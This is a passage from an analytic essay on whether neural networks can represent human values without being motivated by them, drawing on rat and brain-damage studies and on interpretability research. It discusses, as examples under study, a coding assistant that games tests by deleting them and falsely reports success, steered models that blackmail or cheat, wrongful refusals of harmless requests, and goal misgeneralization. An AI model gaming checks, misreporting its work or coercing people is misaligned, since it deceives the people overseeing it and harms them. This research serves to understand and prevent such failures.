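Other risks can arise without clean goals. The coding assistant can learn to cheat on tests through a collection of habits, and those habits can carry over to jobs where they do more harm. An AI can also seek power, or deceive people to get a reward, without a long-term plan to hide its aims from its developers. The claim that an AI can know a value without caring about it doesn't depend on clean goals either. Someone who believes that "honesty is the best policy" but lies when embarrassed has messy motives and still knows what honesty requires.

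### Whether a tangle would pursue anything

A tangle might be too disorganized to be dangerous. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for evidence of this in the mistakes that models make. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is error that the model repeats on every attempt, and variance is error that changes between attempts. If the coding assistant always fails a job by deleting the same test, its error is bias, but if it fails in a different way each time, most of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

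Hägele and colleagues gave several models from 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the same questions and programming tasks, usually at least 30 times each. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was true even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

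*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical reply, points out that this measure covers only how a model's error divides between bias and variance, not how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it is hardly ever wrong, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as coherent. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

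The results are still evidence against the idea that present models fail mainly because they are pursuing a fixed wrong goal. They are weaker evidence about whether a model could pursue one. An assistant that cheated by a different method each time might look inconsistent, depending on what researchers measured, even though it gave the programmer a false report every time.

A disorganized system can also be powerful. A commenter on the critical reply observed that Google can do far more now than when it had fewer than ten employees, even though it is probably less coherent, since its parts work together less well. Soares thinks that if an AI can reliably force the future into a narrow range of outcomes, it will usually be reasonable to describe it as pursuing an objective, however messy it is inside.

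The "if" in that sentence matters because a system that is easily distracted can't do this. Companies want AI that finishes long projects, so they have a strong reason to train it to stay on task. But that persistence may last only for a single run, in which the model works steadily on whatever its user requested. In the next run, it may work just as steadily on something else. That would be much less frightening than one aim that persisted across every run. But an assistant could still delete tests on one job in fifty, for no consistent reason, while knowing each time that the programmer wants to keep them.

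## What the human brain shows about integrated systems

As far as anyone knows, people have no separate goal module either, and their knowledge and motives both depend on one densely connected network of neurons. If knowing can occur without caring in a brain, then keeping both in one network isn't enough to ensure that they occur together. Some of the relevant evidence comes from people with brain damage, but much of it comes from rats.

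### Rats that work for food they don't want

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and also received a second kind for free. The researchers then made some rats averse to the food they had worked for, and others averse to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever but gave them no food, so the rats had to rely on what they had already learned. Rats averse to the food they had earned pressed less than the others. They had evidently connected the lever with that particular food, and weren't just repeating a movement that had been rewarded.

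Later experimenters found that the result depends on the amount of training. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, explain that moderate training might last four daily sessions and extensive training 15. Rats press much less after moderate training once the food has become unpleasant to them, but they keep pressing after extensive training. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second a habit.

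Both kinds can occur within seconds of each other. Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food, and tested them when they were full. The rats went on pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. Somewhere in their brains was the information that food was no longer worth having, but it affected only the chain pulling.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain these results with two methods from reinforcement learning. A model-based learner, which chooses much as the textbook agent does, has a map of what leads to what. It works out the value of pressing the lever by following the map forward. Pressing delivers a pellet, going to the tray gets the pellet, and the pellet is worth, say, 1. If the pellet's worth drops to 0, the next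 calculation gives pressing the lever a value of 0 too.

A model-free learner has no map. It stores one number for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every attempt:

new value = old value + α × (reward + value of the next situation − old value)

Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. After many rewarded presses, the value of pressing settles near 1, but that number contains no information about the pellets it came from. When the pellets become sickening, the value doesn't change until the rat presses again and gets a worse result than expected. Daw and colleagues describe such values as "divorced from the outcomes themselves". They suggest that the brain uses both methods and follows whichever gives the more certain estimate at the time. The model-free method needs a lot of experience before its estimates become certain, which would explain why habits appear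 late.

Damage to particular brain regions can remove either habitual or goal-directed control. Heavily trained rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stop pressing a lever for food they don't want. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front, keep pressing for it even after only moderate training.

The test can mislead, however. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored the change in the food's value after two or eight sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. The first group probably hadn't formed a strong habit, and unlike the last, they didn't reliably tell their own lever from an unfamiliar one. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters studying people sometimes fail to make the outcome undesirable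 enough, so a participant who still wants it appears to be acting out of habit.

The rats also differ from the genie in that the food is something they used to want themselves, whereas the genie knows what someone else wants. But the experiments show how a system can have relevant information and act without using it. If training rewarded a coding assistant thousands of times for clean test reports, it might start producing them out of a habit that no longer depends on what it knows about why programmers want tests. Developers mostly use model-free methods to train language models with rewards. That doesn't mean the finished model acts only from habit, because a network trained by a model-free method can still learn to reason about consequences.

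### Wanting and liking

Studies of rats led the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues to conclude that wanting a reward and liking it do not necessarily go together. Berridge (2018) recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that they had believed otherwise until the late 1980s, when most researchers thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, explains that rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly toward sweet food and work harder for it, and rats with blocked dopamine do the opposite. Neither change reliably alters the reactions that researchers use to measure how much an animal likes a taste.

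This case shows that two states can seem inseparable to the people who study them and still have different causes. It isn't an example of knowing without caring, because liking something isn't the same as knowing about it. But it is a reason to be a little less confident that the idea of a network fully understanding kindness and being unmoved by it is incoherent.

"Wanting" also has a narrow meaning in this research. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson put the word in quotation marks when they mean an urge triggered by a cue such as the sight of a drug. They distinguish this from an ordinary desire with a definite goal, such as wanting to quit. The same brain can contain both, and they can conflict.

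Edmund Rolls disputes the split in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. He argues that a single specification of a reward makes an animal work for it and also produces the emotion when the reward arrives. He thinks this is efficient because genes need to specify each goal only once. He calls the split "apparent" and describes "wanting" as a learned pull toward rewards.

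### The patient who passed the tests

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline, produces something more like the genie. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called E.V.R., a financial officer at a home-building firm who had a brain tumor removed. His intellect and memory remained above average. But according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he divorced twice in two years, drifted between jobs and went bankrupt in a venture with a disreputable partner. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* points out that, unlike lifelong psychopaths, he had learned how to behave and had done so for most of his life.

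Saver and Damasio tested his social knowledge in 1991. In one test, they showed him cartoons of social situations and asked him to choose what would happen next, and he scored in the normal range. It seemed that he still had this knowledge but no longer acted on it.

This doesn't quite show that he had stopped caring about other people. He could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant, and many of his decisions hurt him as much as anyone else. He may have lost something that people need to turn any preference, even a selfish one, into a choice, and that a con artist still has.

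He may also have lost some knowledge that nobody tested. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients, most of them with head wounds from the Vietnam War, with 23 healthy people on a longer version of the cartoon test. Healthy people averaged 24.6 out of 37, while patients with damage on both sides of the brain averaged 17.8. The patients had trouble matching facial expressions and postures to emotions and choosing the missing panel of a cartoon story. They showed no clear deficit in predicting what would happen next, which was the part E.V.R. passed, but Saver and Damasio hadn't given him either of the parts these patients found hard. A man who can't see that his wife is upset may neglect her even if he cares about her.

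In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether patients with this damage lack the motive to empathize. They studied 13 such patients, 13 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 16 healthy people. Before seeing each of 40 photographs of child refugees, participants chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The researchers expected the patients with ventromedial damage to avoid the feelings, but they chose them 47% of the time, compared with 44% for the other patients and 37% for the healthy group. These differences could be due to chance.

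The groups were small, and choosing to think about a refugee's feelings for a few seconds is different from helping the refugee. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that such patients are known to "talk a good game" in the laboratory and fail in real life. They cite an earlier study in which participants overheard someone describing a personal tragedy and then divided money in a game. Healthy people gave more to partners they believed were suffering, but patients with ventromedial damage didn't.

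Damage in infancy has a different effect. Two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old had normal general intelligence, but they reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. The brain function that E.V.R. lost may therefore help people acquire social knowledge, even if much of that knowledge can survive without it. That fits Railton's suggestion that people learn facts and values together. A language model, though, learns most of its social knowledge in pretraining, before anyone rewards it for behaving well.

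### Whether the brain has a separate source of goals

These findings would matter less for neural networks if the brain had something like a goal module. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. In his account, the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex and the striatum, and its outputs are useless at the start of life. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes build its responses in advance, and it sends the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem. A human brainstem might reward gaining status and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts, so the two animals pursue different things even though they learn in similar ways.

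Byrnes thinks that high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts, show that a mind can be intelligent without them. His evidence includes a couple of people he has known well, which is a very small sample. If he is right, people can know about kindness without caring about it, but this is because a separate part of the brain rewards them differently. A critic of Bensinger could accept that and still deny that the same could happen in a system without such a part.

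However, the Steering Subsystem can't hold all of a person's goals. Byrnes says it has no direct access to concepts such as debt or popularity, so it can't contain the goal of getting out of debt. A person acquires that goal through a long interaction between innate rewards and learned ideas. Learned goals can also outlast the beliefs that led to them. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues give the example of a Christian who loses their faith but still thinks it worthwhile to help the poor. They suggest that helping became rewarding in itself through its association with the original goal.

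In AI, the closest counterpart to the brain's Steering Subsystem is the training program, which is not needed to run the finished network. The Steering Subsystem, however, keeps sending rewards throughout a person's life. A finished language model therefore resembles the learned part of the brain more than the whole brain.

Much of the evidence concerns what Byrnes calls the Learning Subsystem, which includes both regions that control lever pressing and the area that E.V.R.'s surgery damaged. The research on wanting is more open to his objection because the dopamine signals involved come from the midbrain, which is part of the brainstem.

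A critic could also object, without relying on Byrnes, that the brain's failures follow divisions that an artificial network may not have. An injury can remove one ability and spare another only if the two depend on at least partly different tissue, and the brain is densely connected but not uniform. The effect of overtraining is harder to dismiss this way, because those rats were not injured and only had more practice. But even they probably shifted from one brain circuit to another.

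### Desires as predictions

Some theorists think the brain is less divided than this. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors. It can revise a prediction to fit the world, or it can act to make the prediction come true. On this view, a desire is just a prediction that the brain acts to make true. The hungry rat presses the lever because it expects not to be hungry later, and so expects itself to press. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, quote leading proponents who see "no essential difference" between desires and beliefs. If that is right, knowing and caring might seem to be the same thing in a system that only predicts.

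Yon and colleagues argue against active inference. On this theory, to reach for a mug, the brain predicts that the hand is already holding it. The brain has to give this false prediction a lot of weight, or sensory evidence would correct it. But more weight for the prediction means less for the senses, so the same state can't both register that the hand is at your side and aim it at the mug. Yet people watch their hands as they reach, and adjust if something knocks them off course. *Active inference and speech motor control* repeats the objection in discussing how people control their speech.

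Yon and colleagues also point to people whose beliefs and urges conflict, such as addicts who feel compelled to take a drug they expect to be unrewarding. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel a strong urge to do something that they believe will have no effect.

Defenders of predictive processing have replied that some predictions take priority over others. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call these "first priors" and use them to explain how predictions can motivate. Another version of the theory has separate predictions about the state of the world and about the actions an agent might take. Yon and colleagues would welcome a theory that identified these two kinds of prediction with beliefs and desires, but they note that it would bring back the distinction predictive processing was supposed to remove.

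The same seems true of first priors. If they resist evidence and drive action, they count as desires by Michael Smith's test, however they are implemented. An agent can also predict someone else's behavior without doing anything to bring it about. For example, you can confidently expect your neighbor to mow his lawn on Sunday without caring whether he does.

Language models are an interesting case for this theory because their predictions can become actions. Before post-training, a model that predicts a command to delete a test will tend to write that command, and if a connected program runs it, the test is deleted. The model can make a separate, accurate prediction that the programmer wants the test kept and still write the command.

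### From brains to transformers

Most of today's language models are transformers, networks that pass all text through the same stack of layers. Rats and people learn facts and motives with much of the same brain machinery, yet they sometimes act against what they know. The brain therefore gives no reason to think that a transformer must care about what it knows people value.

But we can't infer from the brain that this happens in any particular transformer, which has no midbrain and didn't evolve to find food. Anatomy wasn't enough to predict behavior even among rats, which took account of the food's value after 16 sessions but ignored it after 31. Drummond and Niv note that when rats had two levers for two different foods, their choices stayed goal-directed for longer. Perhaps more varied training would also keep a coding assistant's edits more closely tied to what it knows about the programmer.

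## Whether networks represent norms apart from the tendency to act on them

Researchers who have a language model's weights can record all its activations as it answers a question, whereas nobody can record every cell in a rat's brain as it presses a lever. They can also change the activations to see what happens. This lets them investigate whether the model's information about a norm, such as the rule against helping people make weapons, is the same internal state as its tendency to follow that norm.

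### Reading a direction and pushing on it

Each layer of a language model represents a piece of text as a list of activations, often several thousand of them. A probe, like the ones that read the board from Othello-GPT, predicts some property of the text from this list. Most probes multiply each activation by a weight of their own and add up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the model's activations, the w's are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. Together the w's define a direction, and the score rises as the activations move along it.

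Researchers can also find a direction by subtraction. Suppose they run the coding assistant on many jobs in which the programmer wants her tests kept and many in which she wants them deleted. In a simplified layer with only three activations, the averages might be (4, 3, 1) when she wants the tests kept and (0, 0, 1) when she wants them deleted. The difference is (4, 3, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction d = (0.8, 0.6, 0). A new job with activations (3, 1, 7) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 along d. The average score is 5 when she wants the tests kept and 0 when she wants them deleted, so the new job looks slightly more like one where she wants them kept.

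An accurate probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the assistant uses it. A car's speedometer is a good guide to its speed, but pushing the needle won't make the car go faster. To test whether the assistant uses the information, researchers can add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running, which is called steering. Adding 2d changes (3, 1, 7) to (4.6, 2.2, 7) and raises the score to 5. They can also subtract the direction until the score is zero, which is called ablation. Here, subtracting 3d leaves (0.6, −0.8, 7). If the assistant then deletes tests that it would otherwise have kept, the direction affects its behavior. If its behavior doesn't change, the later layers may ignore the direction or get the same information from somewhere else.

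A probe may also detect the wrong property. If every programmer who wants their tests kept happens to write in Python, and all the others write in Java, the probe may only be detecting the language.

Williams discusses a study by Ren and colleagues (2026), who showed language models pairs of conversations and asked which had made them happier. In twelve models, they trained probes to predict the answers from activations. The probes were right 82.9% of the time, almost as often as a statistical model fitted to the answers themselves (84.6%). But the researchers didn't steer the models with the directions the probes found, so the study doesn't show whether those directions help produce the answers or any other behavior.

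### Harmful requests and refusals

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a probe that tells these two groups apart could be detecting harm or detecting a coming refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, got around this by studying mistakes. They collected harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused, and checked which of the two ordinary groups the activations resembled. They worked with versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The result depended on where in the prompt they looked:

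| Model's mistake | Activations at the end of the user's request | Activations at the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a harmful request | Resemble those for refused harmful requests | Resemble those for accepted harmless requests |
| Refuses a harmless request | Resemble those for accepted harmless requests | Resemble those for refused harmful requests |

The prompt ends slightly after the request, with a marker that closes the user's turn. When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request still resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for requests the model was about to accept.

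Zhao and colleagues then computed one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2, they found that the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

To find out what each direction does, the researchers asked the models whether a request, such as how to make a cake, could cause harm. The models had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

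The result for the refusal direction is weaker than it looks, because "no" is also a way of refusing, and a push toward refusal might produce that word whatever the model had concluded about the cake. In the discussion under an online post also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader asked whether this direction produces real refusals at all. One of the researchers replied that it may work in a shallow way, by making the model write refusal words, and left open whether models have any deeper concept of declining to answer.

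A tendency to write "Sorry" is a very weak form of caring. By Ward's test, it is closer to a reflex than to a goal, unless it also leads the model to protect people in other ways. The experiment separates judging that something is harmful from refusing to help with it, but it doesn't separate knowing a value from being motivated to uphold it.

The two directions are also connected. Pushing along the harmfulness direction makes models refuse harmless requests, which suggests that the judgment of harm normally helps cause refusal. The harmfulness direction varies somewhat between types of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent, as if several kinds of knowledge led to the same response. On this reading, a model that accepts a harmful request still has its knowledge of harm, but that knowledge has failed to produce the usual refusal.

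Training can weaken this connection. Zhao and colleagues found that the internal signal of harmfulness was largely unchanged in models retrained to accept harmful requests. A detector they built using this signal was right on 75% of the requests that had persuaded Qwen2 to comply, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model made to spot unsafe requests.

The signal counts as the retrained model's own knowledge only if the model, and not just an outside detector, can still use it. Training can also strengthen the connection between the two directions. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that does this and makes models safer without reducing their general abilities.

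### Directions for what a network favors

Besides refusal, researchers have looked for states that influence what a network goes after. In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a small network that had learned by reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. They found eleven channels, each a grid of activations laid out like a map, that tracked the cheese's location. By editing these activations, they could sometimes send the network to a different square, though their control was only partial. The network also tended to go to the top right corner, near where the cheese had always been in training.

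The edit may have changed only the network's information about where the cheese was, even though the result looks like a new goal. In the textbook agent, that would be a change to P (its beliefs) rather than U (its preferences). A hungry person with an altered map can likewise walk to the wrong restaurant while still wanting dinner.

Directions for character traits are easier to interpret as tendencies to act. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) extracted directions, which they call persona vectors, for traits such as evil and sycophancy. They used these directions to predict when a model would show a trait and to make it do so.

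Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for something more like the textbook agent's U. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which task to complete from pairs drawn from a pool of 6,000. From these choices they worked out a utility for each task, then trained a probe to predict the utilities from activations. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

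They then steered Gemma by adding the direction to the text of one task and subtracting it from the text of the other. Gemma chose a given task from about 1% to 99% of the time, depending on which task they favored and how strongly they steered. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

The probe might only have learned to recognize the topics that Gemma tends to choose. To test this, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character. The probe scored harmless responses 4.52 points higher than harmful ones under Gemma's default persona, but 1.15 points lower under the evil one. For comparison, they trained a second probe on a separate model that only turns text into numbers. This probe still scored the harmless responses higher under the evil persona, but the gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01.

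The harmful responses were equally harmful in both conditions, so the direction in Gemma seems to track what the current character favors, not just what the text describes. This is good evidence that one network can represent both what a task involves and, in a different way, how desirable it is.

The evidence outside this experiment is less consistent. The clear reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers measured activations at the end of a response they had supplied. In the other harmful-task conditions, the gap shrank without reversing. Steering had no comparable effect on Qwen. When the researchers made Qwen sadistic by training instead of instruction, the probe for its usual preferences gave essentially no information about its new ones.

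Williams calls the steering result the best evidence so far that a language model has an internal scale of value that drives its choices. But he points out that removing the steered direction left the model's ordinary choices essentially unchanged. Steering along a direction can therefore control a choice even when the model doesn't need that direction to make it, so Gilg and colleagues have found at most part of the mechanism.

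### One direction for recognizing a value and choosing by it

Other experiments have found directions that seem to be involved both in recognizing a value and in acting on it. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, trained probes to recognize ten values, including equality, curiosity and courage, in abstract descriptions. In six models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters, the same probes also detected the values in accounts of particular events and in written reasoning about decisions. One example of curiosity is a story about children who spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic. Pushing along a value's direction made the models more likely to choose an option that fitted the value.

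The same push had no significant effect on how the models judged the abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's grasp of an abstract value may work as a stable anchor, which would mean that its knowledge stayed the same while its choices changed. A more mundane explanation is that the models were already nearly certain whether each abstract description concerned the value, so a push had little room to change their answers. The researchers had left such near-certain cases out of the tests on events and choices.

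The effect on choices still counts against the view that knowing and caring are entirely separate in these models. A direction that researchers found from descriptions of curiosity also made the models choose more curiously, which is roughly what we would expect from Millikan's idea of a state that describes and directs at once. But the researchers added the direction to the activations by hand, so their experiment doesn't show that simply reading about curiosity would activate it strongly enough to change what a model does next.

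Gilg and colleagues' preference probe also gave different scores to true and false statements in both models, though they had trained it only on choices between tasks. They cite a 2025 study by Lu, Song and Wang, which found a single direction in Qwen2.5-14B that affects judgments of both value and truth. The probe's scores may differ simply because a helpful assistant prefers saying true things. But if approving of something and believing it partly share a direction, developers who try to change a model's preferences may also change what it accepts as true.

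### Moral value in grammar and prices

People easily recognize that a grammatical sentence can describe a terrible act. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models can also distinguish different kinds of goodness. They wrote 68 sentences in which the morality of the act and the number of grammatical mistakes varied independently. For example, they described donating a kidney to a stranger in correct English and again with increasingly bad errors.

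The correlation between moral and grammatical ratings of the sentences was 0.05 for people, 0.58 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.33 for Gemma-2-9B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

Ratings of objects' value showed the same effect. When Qwen rated objects on their own, its ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with retail prices. When the objects appeared in sentences about good or bad deeds, such as a clock on display beside someone selling counterfeit cancer drugs, that correlation fell to 0.24, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the morality of the deed. Neither grammar nor price affected the models' moral ratings.

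Cho and colleagues partly repaired this by ablating the moral direction. Qwen's ratings of grammar improved, and the correlation between its ratings of objects and their prices rose from about 0.20 to 0.55 at best, still well below 0.78. On a separate collection of moral scenarios, ablation reduced the agreement between Qwen's ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68, so much of its moral judgment evidently didn't depend on that one direction.

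Not all models show this entanglement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o mini, all newer than GPT-3.5, kept morality and grammar about as separate as people do, although related models from OpenAI and Google that turn text into numbers still mixed them. The study also tested whether models confuse different kinds of judgment, while the main question here is whether they represent norms separately from the tendency to act on them. A model that values a clock less because of a nearby crime hasn't shown any more concern for the patients who buy the fake drugs than a model that prices the clock correctly.

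### Reward and a sense of doing well

Reinforcement learning changes what a model tends to do, so it offers a closer test. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han and colleagues (2026) trained several models, including Qwen3-4B, on a maze described in text. Each square held one of three emojis with no obvious good or bad associations. One emoji earned a reward, another a penalty, and the third lowered the score by only a tiny amount. The researchers computed one direction for paths that ended in reward and another for paths that ended in a penalty.

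The two directions were nearly opposite, and they also affected tasks unrelated to mazes. When the researchers pushed the model toward the penalty direction, it became less confident in its answers, refused more requests, and interrupted sound reasoning to say that it must have made a mistake. Pushing it toward the reward direction had the reverse effects. Activity along these directions also tracked whether the model had answered math questions correctly.

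Steering had the same effects on a model that had never seen the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training used a scale that already existed, an estimate of how well or badly things are going relative to the model's goals. An outside replication in progress, *functional wellbeing*, has found the opposed directions in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, with cosine similarities of −0.54 and −0.86, where −1 would mean exact opposites. It didn't find them in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had failed to master the maze.

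If rewards work this way more generally, a model's tendency to act and its general representation of success are not separate. But the scale became attached to an arbitrary emoji because the emoji earned reward. If developers reward a coding assistant for clean test reports, its activations may represent a clean report as success in the same way, even when the assistant deleted the tests to get it, because nothing ties the scale to what the programmer wants.

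Williams doubts that the scale amounts to pleasure or pain. A chess player can track how well she is doing without feeling much about it, so the scale might be only an assessment of progress. He adds that Han and colleagues don't report separate values for the model's different options, which one would expect if the scale helped it choose among them. The self-doubt might be a simple version of such a choice, in which a low score makes the model abandon its current approach, but he thinks that needs more evidence. On his reading, the experiment may have found another piece of knowledge, about the model's own performance, rather than a motive.

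### Emotions that change conduct

In an Anthropic study that Williams also examines, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used stories about people to find directions in a model's activations that change the model's own conduct. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, and computed a direction for each emotion. The main axis along which these directions varied had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The model's activations also shifted along this axis when the researchers raised the dose of painkiller in a user's message from safe to dangerous.

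Pushing toward "desperate" made Claude more likely to blackmail someone who stood in its way and to cheat on tasks to score well. Pushing toward "loving" made it more sycophantic. In these cases, a direction that represents an emotion in a story also influences what the model does.

But pushing the model toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so Sofroniew and colleagues infer that positive or negative emotion alone isn't enough to produce it. Williams adds that they steered only with individual emotions, never along the pleasantness scale itself. They therefore have little evidence that the scale makes the model seek more of some things and less of others, as pleasure and displeasure do.

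Other researchers have found that steering affects models differently. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes a direction for the contrast between judging acts by moral rules and judging them by their consequences. Steering along this direction shifted moral reasoning in Mistral-7B as the researchers expected but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B.

The results with desperation are more useful for separating knowledge from action. Pushing Claude toward desperation gave it no new information about what anyone wanted, yet it changed how Claude behaved. A coding assistant might likewise have the same information about a programmer's wishes whether it is "calm" or "desperate", but be much more likely to delete her tests when "desperate". Sofroniew and colleagues' findings suggest that representations of emotion can affect behavior, but they don't show that knowing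 a value makes a model act on it.

### Directions and goal slots

None of these directions is a goal slot, where an engineer could write a new goal for the whole system. The refusal direction contains no description of what the model should protect, and strengthening it makes the model more likely to refuse even harmless requests. Gilg and colleagues' preference direction is a better candidate because it puts a value on each option. But raising the value of one task makes Gemma choose that task without giving the model a lasting aim. Gilg and colleagues also found several directions, at right angles to one another, that predict the model's preferences, so an engineer would have no single place to write a new U.

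Zhao and colleagues' models accepted some harmful requests even though their activations placed those requests among the harmful ones. The failure was therefore in some later step between that judgment and a refusal. A network can lack that step, or have a weak version of it, without having a goal module. Someone who thinks that knowing and caring can differ only where there is a separate store of goals might see these results as support. But the results are a problem for their argument that, without such a store, no part of a network could be missing or wrong while its knowledge was complete.

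The overlaps give Railton and Heylighen some support. If networks learned facts and values together, one would expect a direction used to recognize curiosity to also make a model choose curiously. But a shared direction can connect knowledge to the wrong action as easily as to the right one. Han and colleagues' scale of success, for example, worked as readily for an emoji as it might for a person.

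These experiments are most useful to functionalists, because steering shows what an internal state does wherever it is in the network. But most of the experiments measured a word, a rating or a choice between two options, which doesn't show whether a state would keep moving a model toward the same outcome after its first attempt failed.

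## Whether knowledge and behavior stay together in unfamiliar situations

A coding assistant that has kept every programmer's tests for a year may then be given jobs unlike any it has seen. This would be a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets later. The assistant's understanding of what programmers want might carry over to the new jobs while its habit of respecting their wishes does not. If that happens in networks with no goal module, Bensinger's worry applies to them, however philosophers define "care". The worry is much weaker if knowledge and behavior always succeed or fail together.

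One way to measure this is the knowing–acting gap. Researchers take a set of situations, ask the system what the right action is in each, and separately put it in the same situations to see what it does. The gap is the share in which it identifies the right action and does something else:

knowing–acting gap = situations with a right answer and a wrong action ÷ all situations

Suppose a company tests its assistant on 1,000 familiar jobs and 1,000 of a new kind, in which it works overnight on several connected projects. These are invented results:

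| | Familiar jobs | New jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right action | 960 | 630 |
| Right answer, wrong action | 20 | 300 |
| Wrong answer, right action | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answer, wrong action | 10 | 60 |

The gap is 2% on the familiar jobs and 30% on the new ones. The assistant's answers fell only from 98% correct to 93%, but its actions fell from 97% to 64%.

A small gap doesn't always mean the assistant behaves well. If it had also given the wrong answer on all 360 new jobs where it did the wrong thing, its gap would have been zero, but programmers would have lost just as many tests.

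People who think the distinction needs a separate store of goals can't explain the 300 jobs by saying that the assistant's goals are wrong and its knowledge is right. They could say instead that answering questions and editing code are different skills, and that one carried over better than the other. That may well be true, but by saying so they would concede most of what Bensinger's defenders want.

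A deflationist who counts only the assistant's record up to last month would say that it cared about the tests, while one who also counts what it would do in other situations would say that it never fully did. A functionalist would first need to know whether the state that steers the assistant toward keeping tests is missing on the new jobs, or is present but outweighed by something stronger, such as a drive to finish.

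The assistant did well on 630 new jobs. Someone who thinks a network can know human values without caring about them would say that training connected the assistant's knowledge to its edits only in the kinds of jobs it trained on, but they would still have to explain why these jobs went well.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The first experiments on this kind of failure used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent ran and jumped as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end of the level.

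This is a clear case of goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills. An agent that just died or got stuck would have shown a failure of skill.

An agent that ignores the coin still gets it fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Even that small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

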